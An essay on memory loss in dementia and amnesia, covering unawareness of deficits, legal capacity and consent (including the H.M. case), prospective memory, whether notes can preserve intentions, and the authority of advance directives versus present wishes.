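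Clinicians commonly measure how unaware Alzheimer's patients are of their deficits by asking the patient and a close relative the same questions about the patient's everyday abilities. If the patient reports far fewer problems than the relative, they count the difference as unawareness. Estimates of how many patients are affected range from about a fifth to about four fifths, partly because researchers use different methods and cut-off points. Unawareness generally becomes more common as the disease advances. The comparison can overstate unawareness, because an exhausted or depressed relative may exaggerate the problems.

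Mograbi, Brown and Morris (2009), in a paper subtitled *The petrified self*, describe one way memory loss may keep a patient from realizing he has it. He may notice a mistake as he makes it and even be upset by it. But he doesn't remember enough of these moments to revise his general picture of himself, so he goes on believing that his memory is as good as it was ten years ago.

Suppose the man who promises to ring at six is such a patient. His daughter offers to set an alarm, and he refuses, saying he has never forgotten to ring her. By Searle's test he is more sincere than the patient who knows he forgets, because he fully intends to ring and has no doubt that he can. He is wrong about his ability, but if his daughter sets the alarm anyway, he will be able to keep his promise. The main danger of unawareness for a promise is therefore that the patient will refuse the help he needs to keep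 it.

Unawareness of memory loss can impair a patient's decisions about their own care more. A man who wants to live alone has to weigh the chance that he will leave the gas on. If he doesn't believe that he forgets things, he can't weigh that chance properly, even if he can repeat every word of the warning.

### What the law asks of memory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Owens treats promise and consent as two powers to change what people owe one another simply by declaring it. A promise gives someone else the right to require an action, whereas consent gives someone else permission to act. A patient who consents to an operation has to understand what he is agreeing to, but he doesn't have to do anything later.

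The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs such decisions in England and Wales. Under section 3, a person cannot make a decision for themselves if they are unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate their decision. Section 3(3) provides that retaining the information "for a short period only" does not prevent someone from being able to decide. Without this provision, the retention requirement would disqualify many people with amnesia. According to the Act's Code of Practice, a person needs to retain the information long enough to reach a decision, and notebooks, photographs and voice recorders can help. Ireland's 2015 law contains the same rule on brief retention.

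This rule makes working memory more important than long-term memory, at least for simple decisions. How long the person needs to retain the information depends on the choice. Ten minutes may be enough for deciding about a blood test, but too little for comparing three care homes. The information also has to include the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option, which may take a long time to explain.

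English judges have applied the test to marriage. In 2017, a man with Alzheimer's disease, known in court as DMM, wanted to marry his partner, SD. The National Archives' *DMM, Re (Alzheimer's : marriage : power of attorney)* explains that his will left most of his estate to his three daughters, and that marrying would cancel it. According to the earlier judgment, also at The National Archives, a Dr Bailey found that DMM understood that he would exchange vows and enter into an agreement with another person, and that he could retain and weigh this information.

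The judge ruled that DMM also had to be able to understand, retain and weigh how marrying would affect his will. Hugh Series, an old-age psychiatrist, then examined him on this. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Re DMM*, Series found that DMM remembered that marrying would revoke his will, and understood that he might be unable to make another and that his children might receive less. The judge declared that he had the capacity to marry. The decision applied section 3's retention test to a man with a progressive memory disease, but it doesn't settle how briefly someone can retain information and still pass, because DMM remembered the crucial facts.

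Courts treat a single decision differently from a task that goes on for months. Mental Health Law Online's *A, B and C v X, Y and Z* (2012) concerns an elderly man, X, whose capacity to marry, make a will and manage his affairs was in dispute. Mr Justice Hedley held that X did not lack the capacity to marry. A person must understand the duties that normally come with marriage, not just the words of the ceremony, but the contract is in essence a simple one. Hedley regarded managing one's affairs, however, as a continuing activity whose demands can be unpredictable and urgent, and he was not satisfied that X could do it.

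The same person can therefore have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. According to a judgment at The National Archives, a psychiatrist assessed a care-home resident, QJ, in January 2020. The psychiatrist thought QJ could decide about medical treatment and nutrition, but not about where to live or what care to receive.

### Consent to research, and the case of H.M.

Consent to research is a harder case than consent to treatment, because the participant may gain nothing from taking part. In *Consent without memory*, Craver and Rosenbaum (2018) ask whether someone with episodic amnesia can consent to an experiment, and what episodic memory contributes to anyone's ability to consent. Michaelian, Debus and Perrin (2018), in *The Philosophy of Memory Today and Tomorrow*, summarise Craver and Rosenbaum's answer: people with episodic amnesia probably have the capacities that meaningful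 consent requires, and their consent can last even if they can't recall giving it. The first claim rests partly on the studies of K.C.'s understanding of time. Craver and Rosenbaum know such patients well from working with them, but they also have a stake in the answer.

H.M.'s case shows how consent can go wrong in practice. He took part in research for 53 years, according to NOVA's *The Man Who Couldn't Remember*, and never came to remember Suzanne Corkin, the MIT neuroscientist who studied him for much of that time. In a 2016 interview with the blogger Neuroskeptic, *More on "Patient H.M."*, the journalist Luke Dittrich, a grandson of H.M.'s surgeon, described who signed the consent forms. At first, one of H.M.'s parents signed them. Later, Lillian Herrick, who had taken him in, signed them without any legal authority. From 1981 until 1991 or 1992, only H.M. signed.

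In 1991, a Connecticut court appointed Herrick's son, Tom Mooney, as H.M.'s conservator, a guardian with legal authority to decide for him. MIT had pushed for the appointment, and Dittrich infers from this that it had concluded H.M. could not consent. But an institution might seek a conservator because it is unsure about a patient's capacity or wants legal protection, which weakens this inference. Dittrich also objects that H.M. had closer living relatives, whom no one consulted. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences (2016) replied that the court had followed a valid process, with notice of a hearing and a lawyer for H.M., and that Mooney's family had cared for H.M. for years.

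Dittrich raises the more troubling possibility that H.M. was inclined to agree to whatever anyone asked. The surgeon had also removed much of his amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions, and animals with damage there tend to become docile. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences recalls H.M.'s "genial enthusiasm" and his frequent remark that what researchers learned from him would help others. That remark suggests that he understood the purpose of the research and valued it. His enthusiasm is harder to interpret, because a docile man who didn't want to be there might have seemed just as cheerful.

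Asking for consent repeatedly might show whether someone is willing or merely docile, which a signature can't show. H.M. couldn't remember his previous answer, so he had to think about each request afresh. A researcher could have explained a study to him on several days and compared his replies. To check whether he was just being agreeable, the researcher could sometimes have asked, "Would you rather go home?" If H.M. had said yes to that as readily as to the experiment, his consent would have been weak evidence that he wanted to take part.

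Another safeguard is to have a legally appointed guardian with the patient's interests at heart make the decision. In Scientific American's *When Patients Can't Give Informed Consent to Be Research Subjects*, the neuropsychologist Brian Levine defends research done this way. His extreme example is brain-scanning studies of barely conscious patients, some of whom could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining different activities. Those patients couldn't have agreed in advance, but someone like H.M. can be asked every time. Researchers should keep asking him even when a guardian has consented.

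### Withdrawing consent that one has forgotten

Many studies last longer than a participant with amnesia can remember agreeing to take part. Participants have the right to withdraw, but it may seem that nobody can withdraw consent he doesn't know he gave. If so, a patient's consent to a continuing procedure would lapse as soon as he forgot giving it, because he would no longer control what happened next.

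A patient might agree at nine in the evening to sleep with electrodes on his scalp, then wake at three with no idea why he is covered in wires. He can still ask what they are and tell the nurse to take them off, even if he doesn't remember agreeing to them. He needs to know what the wires are for and that he is free to stop, and the nurse can tell him both, much as the wife supplied the reminder at six. If he then decides to carry on, he has renewed his consent.

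Ordinary medical practice also counts against the objection. A patient under general anaesthetic can't withdraw consent, yet his consent lasts until the surgeon has finished. Someone who let a hospital keep a tissue sample may have forgotten about it five years later, but few would say that her permission ended when she forgot. A letter from the hospital might help her remember the decision, whereas the patient with amnesia would have to learn of it anew. But he could still read the letter and object.

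The objection is stronger when a participant would have to notice a study's effects over time. Suppose a man takes a tablet every morning for three months and has a headache every afternoon. With a normal memory he would notice the pattern and might drop out, but if he has amnesia, each headache seems to him like the only one, and he may agree to another tablet each morning. Asking for his consent again every day doesn't solve this unless someone also keeps a record of the headaches and shows it to him.

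Brain donation is a harder case still, because the patient has no procedure to notice while he is alive. MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014) says that Corkin explained the proposal to H.M. and his conservator in 1992. Dittrich says that the conservator donated the brain, while MIT describes H.M. as the donor. H.M. lived until 2008, which in principle gave him sixteen years to change his mind, but he could do so only if someone raised the subject again, explained it as though for the first time, and was prepared to accept a refusal.

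## Does an intention survive being forgotten, and can a notebook carry it?

A man with severe memory loss promises at noon to ring his daughter at six. He has forgotten the promise by half past twelve, but he still rings her because of his alarm and a note by the telephone. Perhaps his intention lasted all afternoon and the alarm reactivated it, or perhaps it had gone and he formed a new one after reading the note. His daughter gets her call either way. But if he had to decide again at six, he could as easily have decided not to ring, so his decision at noon did little to settle whether he would.

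### How often patients do what they intended

Psychologists distinguish two components of prospective memory, which Román-Caballero and Mioni (2024) describe in *Time-Based and Event-Based Prospective Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Disease*. The retrospective component stores what a person means to do and when. The prospective component brings the intention to mind at the right moment without a prompt. Suppose a woman means to post a letter but walks past the postbox with it in her bag. If she remembers as soon as her husband asks about the letter, only the prospective component has failed. If his question means nothing to her, the retrospective component has failed too.

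Laboratory tests give people something else to do in the meantime. Participants might answer general knowledge questions while also trying to call the examiner every five minutes or respond whenever a certain word comes up. (Researchers have since given similar tests to language models.) To combine studies that used different tests, Román-Caballero and Mioni calculate an effect size:

g = J × (average score of patients − average score of controls) / SD

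SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within the groups. J is a small correction for studies with few participants. A g of −1 means the average patient scored one standard deviation below the average healthy person.

An earlier review, *Remember to Buy Milk on the Way Home!* (van den Berg, Kant and Postma, 2012), found an effect of −1.62 for dementia and −1.24 for mild cognitive impairment, a state between normal ageing and dementia. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Román-Caballero and Mioni had more data (46 studies and 4,668 participants) and found smaller deficits, −1.45 for Alzheimer's disease and −0.89 for mild cognitive impairment, with a significant difference between them. If healthy people's scores follow a normal distribution, the average Alzheimer's patient does worse than about 93% of healthy people, and the average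 person with mild cognitive impairment does worse than about 81%. Reported deficits have shrunk as research has accumulated, which Román-Caballero and Mioni tentatively attribute to more reliable study designs.

These deficits are large, but ordinary memory tests don't reliably identify who has them. Van den Berg and colleagues found only a modest correlation between remembering to act and remembering past information (a median of 0.27). *Evaluating Different Aspects of Prospective Memory* (Hernandez Cardenache, Burguera and colleagues, 2014) describes the Miami Prospective Memory Test, which therefore scores the intention to act separately from recall of the details and the need for reminders. A patient can get credit for knowing that he was supposed to do something even if he can't say what. On this test, 48.6% of people whose mild cognitive impairment affected memory showed a deficit,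 compared with 10.0% of healthy older people.

Researchers have studied prospective memory much less in amnesia. Lloyd, Oudman and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic future thinking together with observational learning benefits prospective memory*, tested patients with Korsakoff's syndrome. The patients sorted pictures of household objects into rooms by touching a screen. They were then told to do something extra, such as press the space bar whenever they saw an apple. After a distraction of up to five minutes, they went back to sorting, and the apple appeared seven times in 45 pictures.

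In the first experiment, nine patients took the test twice, and across all those tests they pressed the bar for only one apple. They had usually forgotten the instruction, and could recall it afterwards only about 17% of the time, even when an experimenter asked whether they remembered anything about an apple.

In the second experiment, the researchers added a silent video of someone carrying out the instruction. The 26 patients who saw it could state the instruction afterwards 73% of the time. Yet without further help, the typical patient still responded to none of the seven apples, while the typical control, who had alcohol use disorder but not Korsakoff's syndrome, responded to all of them. Many patients evidently knew what they were supposed to do, at least when asked, but seeing an apple did not prompt them to do it. Vividly imagining the action beforehand raised the average score from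 a little over one to about two, mainly because the least impaired patients improved.

Damage to the front of the brain can separate the two components even more sharply. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes a patient, G.P., who had to carry out several actions after a set time. G.P. never started any of them unprompted, whereas healthy people nearly always did. Once the examiner gave a prompt, G.P. carried out 15 actions correctly, compared with an average of 15.3 for healthy people.

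G.P. therefore needs only an alarm to signal that the time has come. The Korsakoff patients in the first experiment would also need to be told what the alarm was for, and the man by the telephone is in the same position at six.

### Feelings and habits that outlast recall

People may still be affected by an event they cannot recall. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, showed sad and happy film clips to patients with severe amnesia from hippocampal damage (five patients, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*). Five to ten minutes after the clips, most could recall a few details and some could recall nothing, while healthy people remembered six to eight times as much. But the patients still felt sad or happy half an hour later. One woman had cried for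 several minutes and then could not remember any detail of what had made her cry.

Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014), in *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, repeated the procedure with 17 Alzheimer's patients and 17 healthy people. The patients' emotions, especially sadness, again outlasted their memory of the films. Feinstein suggested that sadness lingers in amnesia because patients who don't know its cause can't come to terms with it. He did not test this. Another researcher told *National Geographic* that he could have done so by telling some patients why they were sad.

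Claparède's patient kept something more specific than a mood, since she drew back her hand from the man who had pricked it. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* explains her reaction by proposing that the amygdala can learn from a stressful event independently of the hippocampus. Skills also last, and according to *Embodiment and personal identity in dementia*, people with Alzheimer's disease can handle cutlery or a toothbrush long after they have lost the words for them, and some can even learn to waltz, if their surroundings support the skill.

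None of these is yet an intention. A sad person may want the feeling to stop, but sadness doesn't determine whether she should phone her sister or go for a walk. Claparède's patient performed a definite action, but she had never decided on it. If she had planned to avoid him, she could have cancelled the plan after hearing that he had thrown the pin away, but she could not have called off this action in the same way. A habit of brushing one's teeth comes closer, because people can acquire habits on purpose. But it depends on a familiar, recurring setting, so it doesn't help with something that has to happen once, next Saturday.

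Feelings can still affect whether a person keeps a commitment. One of Feinstein's patients said that when she felt really sad, she had to find out why. If the man's daughter complains at seven that he hasn't rung, he may still feel uneasy at half past and go looking for the reason. The unease might lead him to the note, but he could not work out from the unease alone whom to ring.

### Why intentions resist reconsideration

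In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention is more than a strong desire. People have limited time to think and must coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. They could not manage this if every choice stayed open until the moment of action. An intention settles what to do, so someone who has one will normally stick to it without going over the reasons again.

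The woman who plans to visit her sister on Saturday turns down an invitation to lunch that day because she intends to go. If she merely wanted to go, she would have to weigh that wish again on Saturday morning against her wish to stay in bed. Bratman thinks she has good reason to reconsider if her sister comes down with flu. But a person who reopened the question every time it crossed her mind would lose most of the benefit of having decided.

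On this account, much of an intention's role is to shape other decisions before the time comes to act on it, and an alarm can't do this. Suppose that at three o'clock a friend invites the man with amnesia to a film that starts at half past five. He knows of no reason to refuse, so he accepts, and at six the alarm goes off in an empty house. His noon decision would rule out the film only if he also had a diary and the habit of checking it before he agreed to anything.

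### Grünbaum's argument that notes are not enough

Even if the man is at home at six, he may no longer have the intention. In *Memory and Commitment to Do*, the University of Copenhagen philosopher Grünbaum argues that a note alone cannot preserve an intention.

Grünbaum begins with someone who stops assembling an IKEA wardrobe to have lunch. Afterwards she picks up where she left off, without deciding again whether to build it. Grünbaum infers that she must have kept her commitment to the task as well as a description of it, because a description such as "assembling my new wardrobe" leaves open whether to continue.

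According to Grünbaum, remembering a commitment to act *is* being committed. The commitment persists in a dormant form, much as a person knows a friend's birthday while thinking about something else, and remembering it makes it active again. He calls this the state-transition account. This kind of memory must be more than information about a past commitment, whether that is an episodic memory of deciding or knowledge of the fact that one decided. A man may vividly remember the New Year's Eve on which he resolved to learn Russian, and know that he made the resolution, but have no intention of learning it now.

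Grünbaum illustrates life without such a memory through Leonard Shelby, the amnesic hero of the film *Memento*, who uses notes and photographs to hunt the man he believes killed his wife. Grünbaum imagines him reading "Find him and kill him". Leonard can't tell who "him" is, or whether the words express his own intention, one he has already carried out, or an order meant for someone else. He can only form a belief about what his past self may have wanted, and then work out what to do about it.

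Grünbaum then imagines a version of Leonard, the "internalist Shelby", who stores the same messages in his brain, in words or pictures, and retrieves them when he needs them. Grünbaum thinks he is no better off, because he still receives a message from the past and has to decide whether to act on it. A record that only states what someone decided, wherever it is stored, leaves its reader to deliberate again, and an agent who keeps deliberating again has no stable intentions. Grünbaum concludes that if a person completely lacked the internal form of memory for intentions, calendars and electronic reminders would not make up for it.

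Some of Leonard's trouble comes from bad notes. "Find him and kill him" includes no name, date or author, and a fuller message would answer most of Grünbaum's questions about it. Working out what a message means is also different from reconsidering whether to act on it. The man by the telephone may need a moment to remember which Anna his note refers to, without asking himself whether she deserves a call.

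But a clearer note doesn't answer Grünbaum's main point. However much detail the man reads about his decision at noon, he is still reading *about* it, and he could understand every word and feel no more bound than if a stranger had written it. Grünbaum's argument is weaker where it claims that such a note should make its reader deliberate. A night nurse who reads on a chart that a patient is due a tablet at six doesn't decide again whether the patient needs the drug. She trusts the chart and has a general policy of following it. A man with amnesia could treat his own notes the same way. He would have forgotten the particular decision but would still be committed to acting on his notes.

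He must already have that general commitment when he picks up the note. A second note that reads "Always follow your notes" would have the same problem as the first. Grünbaum is therefore right that something internal has to last, but it need not be the intention to ring Anna. It could be a policy he adopted before his illness or learned afterwards through long repetition.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), however, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a notebook can hold a person's beliefs. They compare two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked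 it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory does in hers.

They attach conditions to this claim. Otto has to consult the notebook constantly and rarely act without it when it is relevant. He has to be able to get at the information easily, and to accept it automatically, as Inga accepts what she remembers. They also suggest that he must have consciously endorsed the information in the past, and that it must be in the notebook for that reason, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

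Otto's notebook contains an address, which is a matter of belief, but his wish to see the exhibition is in his own mind. Suppose the notebook instead contained the words "Go to the museum on Thursday", and by Thursday he had forgotten about the exhibition. He can accept the address automatically just by taking it as true, but to accept the plan automatically he has to take it as settled, put on his coat and leave. Grünbaum doubts that a record could ever be enough for that.

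Grünbaum could even grant that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, because he has already argued that a Leonard with his notes inside his skull would still lack stable intentions. The notebook may hold Otto's beliefs, including beliefs about what he has decided, without holding his commitments. In the wider debate about dementia, Carter's (2024) *The person as environmentally integrated* draws on extended cognition to defend the view that dementia does not inevitably destroy a person. Someone could likewise agree with her that Otto remains a person, with the help of things around him, and still wonder whether he remains committed to going to the museum on Thursday.

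The answer depends on how Otto treats his entries. The entry "Go to the museum on Thursday" has the stability that Bratman thinks an intention needs if Otto habitually goes when he reads it, unless the museum is closed or he is ill. It lacks that stability if he reads it every Thursday morning and asks himself whether he feels like going.

### Patients who live by alarms and notes

Some people with amnesia build reliable systems of this kind. The best known, J.C., was a law student at Cambridge when a brain haemorrhage left him with dense amnesia. The British neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson followed him for years, and he co-wrote a 1997 article about how he coped. Over about a decade he built a system based on a watch with alarms, a dictaphone and a personal organiser. He lived alone and worked for himself, although he could not remember what he had done earlier in the day.

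J.C. is about as unlike Leonard as someone with such poor memory could be. He knew that his memory was bad, his reasoning was intact, and he had spent years refining his aids. But he is one very able man, and his success doesn't show how many patients could do the same. A patient who doesn't know that he forgets would see no reason to start using aids.

In a randomised crossover trial published in 2001, Wilson and her colleagues tested a much simpler aid called NeuroPage, a service that sent reminders to a pager. The 143 participants had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation. Some received the pager for seven weeks while the others waited, and then the groups swapped. More than 80% of those who completed the 16-week trial were significantly more successful with the pager than before at everyday tasks such as taking medicine and keeping appointments. Most of them were still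 doing better seven weeks after giving it back.

The trial is good evidence that reminders work, but it doesn't show whether Grünbaum or his critics are right. Some participants may have been like G.P., who still had the intention and needed only a signal. Others may have had no idea what they had planned until the pager went off. The lasting benefit suggests that some tasks had become routine after seven weeks of prompts. Routine would help a man take his tablets every morning, but it wouldn't help him remember a single call to his daughter.

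Using a device requires learning, which is what people with amnesia find hardest. Eva Svoboda and Brian Richards, at the Baycrest centre in Toronto, got round this by relying on memory for skills, which amnesia tends to spare. In a 2009 case study, they taught a person with amnesia to use a smartphone calendar by breaking each operation into small steps and gradually withdrawing their prompts. They and their colleagues later trained ten people with moderate to severe memory problems in this way, and reported that the participants' everyday memory improved.

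Lloyd and colleagues mention two single cases, a Korsakoff patient who benefited from a smartwatch and an Alzheimer's patient who benefited from Google Calendar. They add that such patients have to keep using the aid indefinitely to maintain the benefit. They also cite a study in which severely amnesic patients improved at a repeated task when they got immediate feedback each time they forgot it, and the improvement was still present 24 hours later.

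The general policy that the man by the telephone needs could plausibly be stored as a trained skill of this sort. He can learn to write a plan down at once, and to do what the screen shows when the alarm sounds, without remembering the lessons. Each new entry then supplies the particular action. If J.C. managed this way, Grünbaum's conclusion would be true of Leonard as Grünbaum describes him, but not of J.C., who had kept or rebuilt enough internal memory to use his notes.

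Patients who act on reminders might also just be obeying them. Someone who does whatever the telephone displays is not carrying out an intention of his own. None of these studies recorded what patients thought between reading a reminder and acting on it. An experiment could test this by sending patients a mixture of their own plans and a stranger's suggestions, each at a slightly inconvenient moment. If they followed both equally, they would be doing as they were told, whereas if they questioned both equally, Grünbaum's account of notes would look right. A patient who readily carried out his own plans but stopped to think about the stranger's would be treating his notes as decisions he had already made.

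### Clive Wearing's diary

Clive Wearing wrote constantly, but his diary never worked for him in this way. Page after page consists of times of day, each followed by a statement that he is now truly awake for the first time. When he wrote a new entry, he often crossed out the last one, because he was certain that he had not been awake until that moment. He recognised the handwriting as his own but insisted that he had not been conscious when he wrote the entries, and he became angry if anyone pressed him about it.

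Wearing met several of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. He kept the diary at hand, could read it easily and had endorsed each entry when he wrote it. But he could not accept the entries afterwards, because he thought that his past self had hardly existed. Recognising one's handwriting is therefore not enough to make an old entry one's own. The reader must also believe that the person who wrote it was in a fit state to be taken seriously. J.C., by contrast, trusted his past self to have had good reasons.

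Wearing's diary is a limited test, because it contains reports about being awake and almost no plans. He might have followed an instruction such as "Lunch at one" without caring who had written it. But it would have been hard to get him to honour a promise by showing him his signature.

### What a note has to record

Grünbaum's questions about "Find him and kill him" can help us write better notes. A note needs to settle at least five things if its reader is to carry on without deciding again.

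| What the note records | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What to do, and when | "Ring Anna at six on Tuesday" | He rings on the wrong day |
| Why | "She wants to know how the scan went" | Anna drops in at five and hears the news, but he still rings |
| To whom he owes it | "I promised her at lunch" | He thinks it was only a plan of his own, and drops it |
| Whether he has done it | A box to tick, with the time of the call | He rings three times, or not at all |
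| Who may cancel it | "Only Anna can call this off" | His brother tells him not to bother, and he thinks that settles it |

The record of whether he has done it is the easiest of these to get wrong. He can write all the others at noon, while he still knows what he has promised. But he has to tick the box just after the call, when he may be distracted, and within minutes he will have no other way of knowing that he made it. If he forgets the tick, he may call his daughter again, which would only amuse her. With heart tablets, the same mistake could lead to a double dose, so a pillbox with a compartment for each day is safer than a tick. Taking the tablet empties the compartment, so he doesn't have to remember to record it.

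Deciding how much to write about the reasons is harder. If he records none, he can't recognise when circumstances have changed enough to justify thinking again. But a long list of points for and against would tempt him to weigh them all again. Suppose he has decided to stop driving. The note "Don't drive. Two near-accidents in May, and Dr Patel agrees" gives him enough reason to resist driving when he finds his car keys. If he also wrote down how much he would miss his trips to the coast, he might decide the other way each time he felt lonely. Adding a condition for reopening the matter, such as "Ask Dr Patel again in September", would also help.

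Only Anna can release him from his promise, so he needs to know that it is a promise before he crosses it out. When she releases him, someone must remove the old note, or he will find it the next day and feel bound again. Developers who give AI agents a ledger of their commitments have to make similar choices about what it should contain.

### Trust and tampering

A complete note is useful only if the reader believes it, but a reader who believes it automatically is easy to deceive. Anyone who can reach Otto's notebook can change where he thinks the museum is, and anyone who can reach the note by the telephone can give its reader a plan he never made. A nephew might write "Lend Peter £500. You promised". Clark and Chalmers's condition that the reader must have endorsed the information in the past explains what is wrong with the forgery, but it doesn't help him detect it, because when he reads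 the note he can't remember what he agreed to.

In *Memento*, Leonard writes down a false clue about an acquaintance, Teddy, knowing that he will soon forget why and will treat Teddy as the killer he is looking for. The note is in his handwriting and nobody has altered it, so it would pass a test of authenticity. It misleads him because he intended it to when he wrote it. A person with a normal memory can also deceive himself, but he would find it much harder to do so by writing down something he knew to be false.

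Some precautions take little effort. A missing sheet is easier to spot in a bound diary with numbered pages than in a pile of loose notes. A voice recording is harder for most people to fake than a line written in capitals, though software that imitates voices has made it less secure. Another person can also prompt him or keep a copy, though what carers are entitled to insist on is a separate question. A promise is easier to check than a private plan, because Anna probably remembers what her father told her. If his note and her memory disagree, at least one of them will notice that something is wrong. If he has told nobody about a plan, the note is the only evidence of it.

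Extra checks, however, can take away the stability the man gained by writing his intention down. If he has to compare the handwriting, play back a recording and ring a witness before he acts on a note, he is again thinking about whether to do it. Most people with good memories avoid this problem because they rarely have reason to suspect that someone has rewritten their plans. A patient can come closest to their position by checking in advance. He can keep one notebook that few people have access to and go over it each week with someone he trusts, so that when the alarm sounds at six he can read the page and pick up the telephone.

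## Do statements of value made in dementia carry the person's authority?

Something must preserve a promise to phone at six until then, but an avowal may not need preserving, because it states an attitude the speaker has now. Suppose Ruth, who has Alzheimer's disease, tells every visitor that she wants to stay in her house because somebody has to feed the birds in winter. She says this each morning as if for the first time. Before she became ill, she had no interest in birds, and she signed a statement asking to move to a care home near her son once she could no longer manage alone.

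Her neighbour Harold has the same disease and signed the same kind of statement. He tells his daughter he would hate to leave home, and an hour later he tells his son he would be glad to go somewhere with more company.

Both signed an advance directive, a document in which people set out, while they can still decide, how others should treat them when they no longer can. Directives usually concern medical treatment, but the same problem arises over where to live. Even if Ruth lacks the legal capacity to make this decision, her son still has to choose between following the directive she signed and doing what she says now.

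### Making up one's mind

People normally accept what others say about their own attitudes without asking for evidence. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the American philosopher Richard Moran argues that the most important reason is that a person's attitudes are hers to settle and to answer for. He thinks this is left out when the practice is explained by each person having a better view of her own mind than anyone else does. A man who is asked whether he believes it will rain, for example, looks at the sky rather than examining his mind. He answers the question about his belief by answering the question about the weather, and in doing so he makes up his mind. Philosophers call this feature of belief transparency.

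Moran contrasts this with a woman in psychoanalysis whose analyst persuades her, from evidence about her own behaviour, that she believes someone close to her has betrayed her. But when she asks herself whether the person did betray her, she sees no reason to think so. She can report the belief, perhaps correctly, but she can't avow it.

This procedure does not require remembering earlier avowals. Ruth thinks about the birds in January and concludes that somebody must feed them. Remembering that she said so yesterday would tell her something about herself, but it would not change the birds' need for food. She does need other kinds of memory, to hold the question in mind while she answers it and to know what winter does to birds.

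Ruth's concern may last even though she forgets expressing it. If she fills the feeder whenever she notices that it is empty, with nobody there to ask her about it, then she still has the attitude between her statements. This would answer someone who objected that making up one's mind implies that it stays made up. If her concern vanished whenever she stopped talking, she would have hardly any attitude to speak for.

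Harold's daughter talks about his garden and his son about the long evenings, so he may be weighing whatever reasons are in front of him and reaching a real conclusion each time. Or he may be working out what each of them hopes to hear, in which case he isn't avowing anything. His words alone don't show which he is doing.

Moran's account also leaves open how other people should respond to an avowal. A ten-year-old can avow a wish to leave school, with full authority about what she wants, and her parents may still send her. We would need a separate argument to settle whether Ruth's avowals should decide where she lives.

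### Dworkin and the case of Margo

The best-known argument against giving such statements the final word comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what seemed a random order. Firlik described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. Dworkin imagines that Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needs such treatment. He holds that her doctors should let her die.

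Dworkin has two arguments, which *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) traces to a single idea. One concerns autonomy. Dworkin thinks we let people make their own decisions to protect their ability to lead a life shaped by their own sense of what matters. He rejects the common view that we do so because people know their own interests best. Persistent smokers show that this is often false, he argues, yet we still let people smoke. In his view Margo, who has dementia, has lost the ability to shape her life in this way, and she last used it when she signed the directive.

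The other argument concerns her welfare. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which people have in the things they do because they enjoy them, from critical interests, which make a life better as a whole when they are satisfied. A man may enjoy watching football but see being a good father as part of what makes his life a success. Margo still enjoys her days, but according to Dworkin, she can no longer think about what would make her life as a whole go well, so she has no present opinion about her critical interests. In his view, she still has those interests because they concern her whole life, including how it ends, and the directive records what she thought about them.

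Dworkin would follow the signed statement for both Ruth and Harold. He would want them to be comfortable, but it makes no difference to him that Ruth has said the same thing for a year while Harold changes his answer within the hour. This result is uncomfortable, but he could defend it by pointing out that holding an attitude steadily isn't the same as reflecting on it, and that a brain disease might produce a steady attitude as easily as a changeable one.

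### Dresser's objections

The American law professor Rebecca Dresser objects on behalf of the person as she is now. She doubts that critical and experiential interests are as distinct as Dworkin's argument requires. Many people live day to day without a plan for their whole lives, and their projects are hard to separate from their pleasures. Ruth may have given her statement only ten minutes' thought at a solicitor's office before signing it.

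Dresser also points out that before her illness, Margo had no experience of living with dementia and couldn't know what treatments doctors would later be able to offer. A directive is therefore often a healthy person's guess about what life with dementia would be like.

If the directive loses its authority for these reasons, decisions have to be based on the patient's current interests instead. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a defence of this approach, which holds that a patient's interests depend on the abilities she still has. Dignity and privacy matter to most people, but on this view it makes no sense to say that they affect the well-being of someone too impaired to have any notion of them.

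This approach works well for Harold because his carers don't have to decide which of his answers is the real one. They can arrange a trial stay in the care home and see whether he eats, sleeps and talks to people there. It is less adequate for Ruth. Losing the garden would make her unhappy, so her present interests count against the move. But a film of garden birds that kept her just as content would also satisfy her interests in this sense, without meeting her request for someone to feed the birds.

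### Jaworska on valuing and desiring

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, takes such requests more seriously. She accepts most of Dworkin's ideas but disputes a crucial premise in each of his arguments. Against the argument from welfare, she argues that people with dementia may still be able to generate critical interests, because this requires only the capacity to value, not the ability to survey one's life as a whole.

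Three features distinguish valuing something from just desiring it. People think their values are correct, but they needn't think this of their desires. Someone who stops wanting an ice cream, for example, doesn't think he has made a mistake or lost anything. Values are also tied to people's sense of their own worth. Finally, people think it is important to realise their values whether or not they will experience the result.

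Ruth's concern has all three features. She thinks anyone who let the birds starve would be doing wrong, and she is ashamed when she finds the feeder empty. She would also want someone to fill it while she was in hospital and couldn't see it, so the film would be no substitute.

Jaworska's best-known example of a real patient comes from the psychologist Steven Sabat, who spent long periods talking with people who had Alzheimer's disease. Dr B., a retired scientist, dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler" but became deeply interested in Sabat's research, which he called "the project" and regarded as scientific work he was contributing to. He couldn't have planned a study himself. Jaworska's point is that he still thought the work worth doing and took pride in his part in it.

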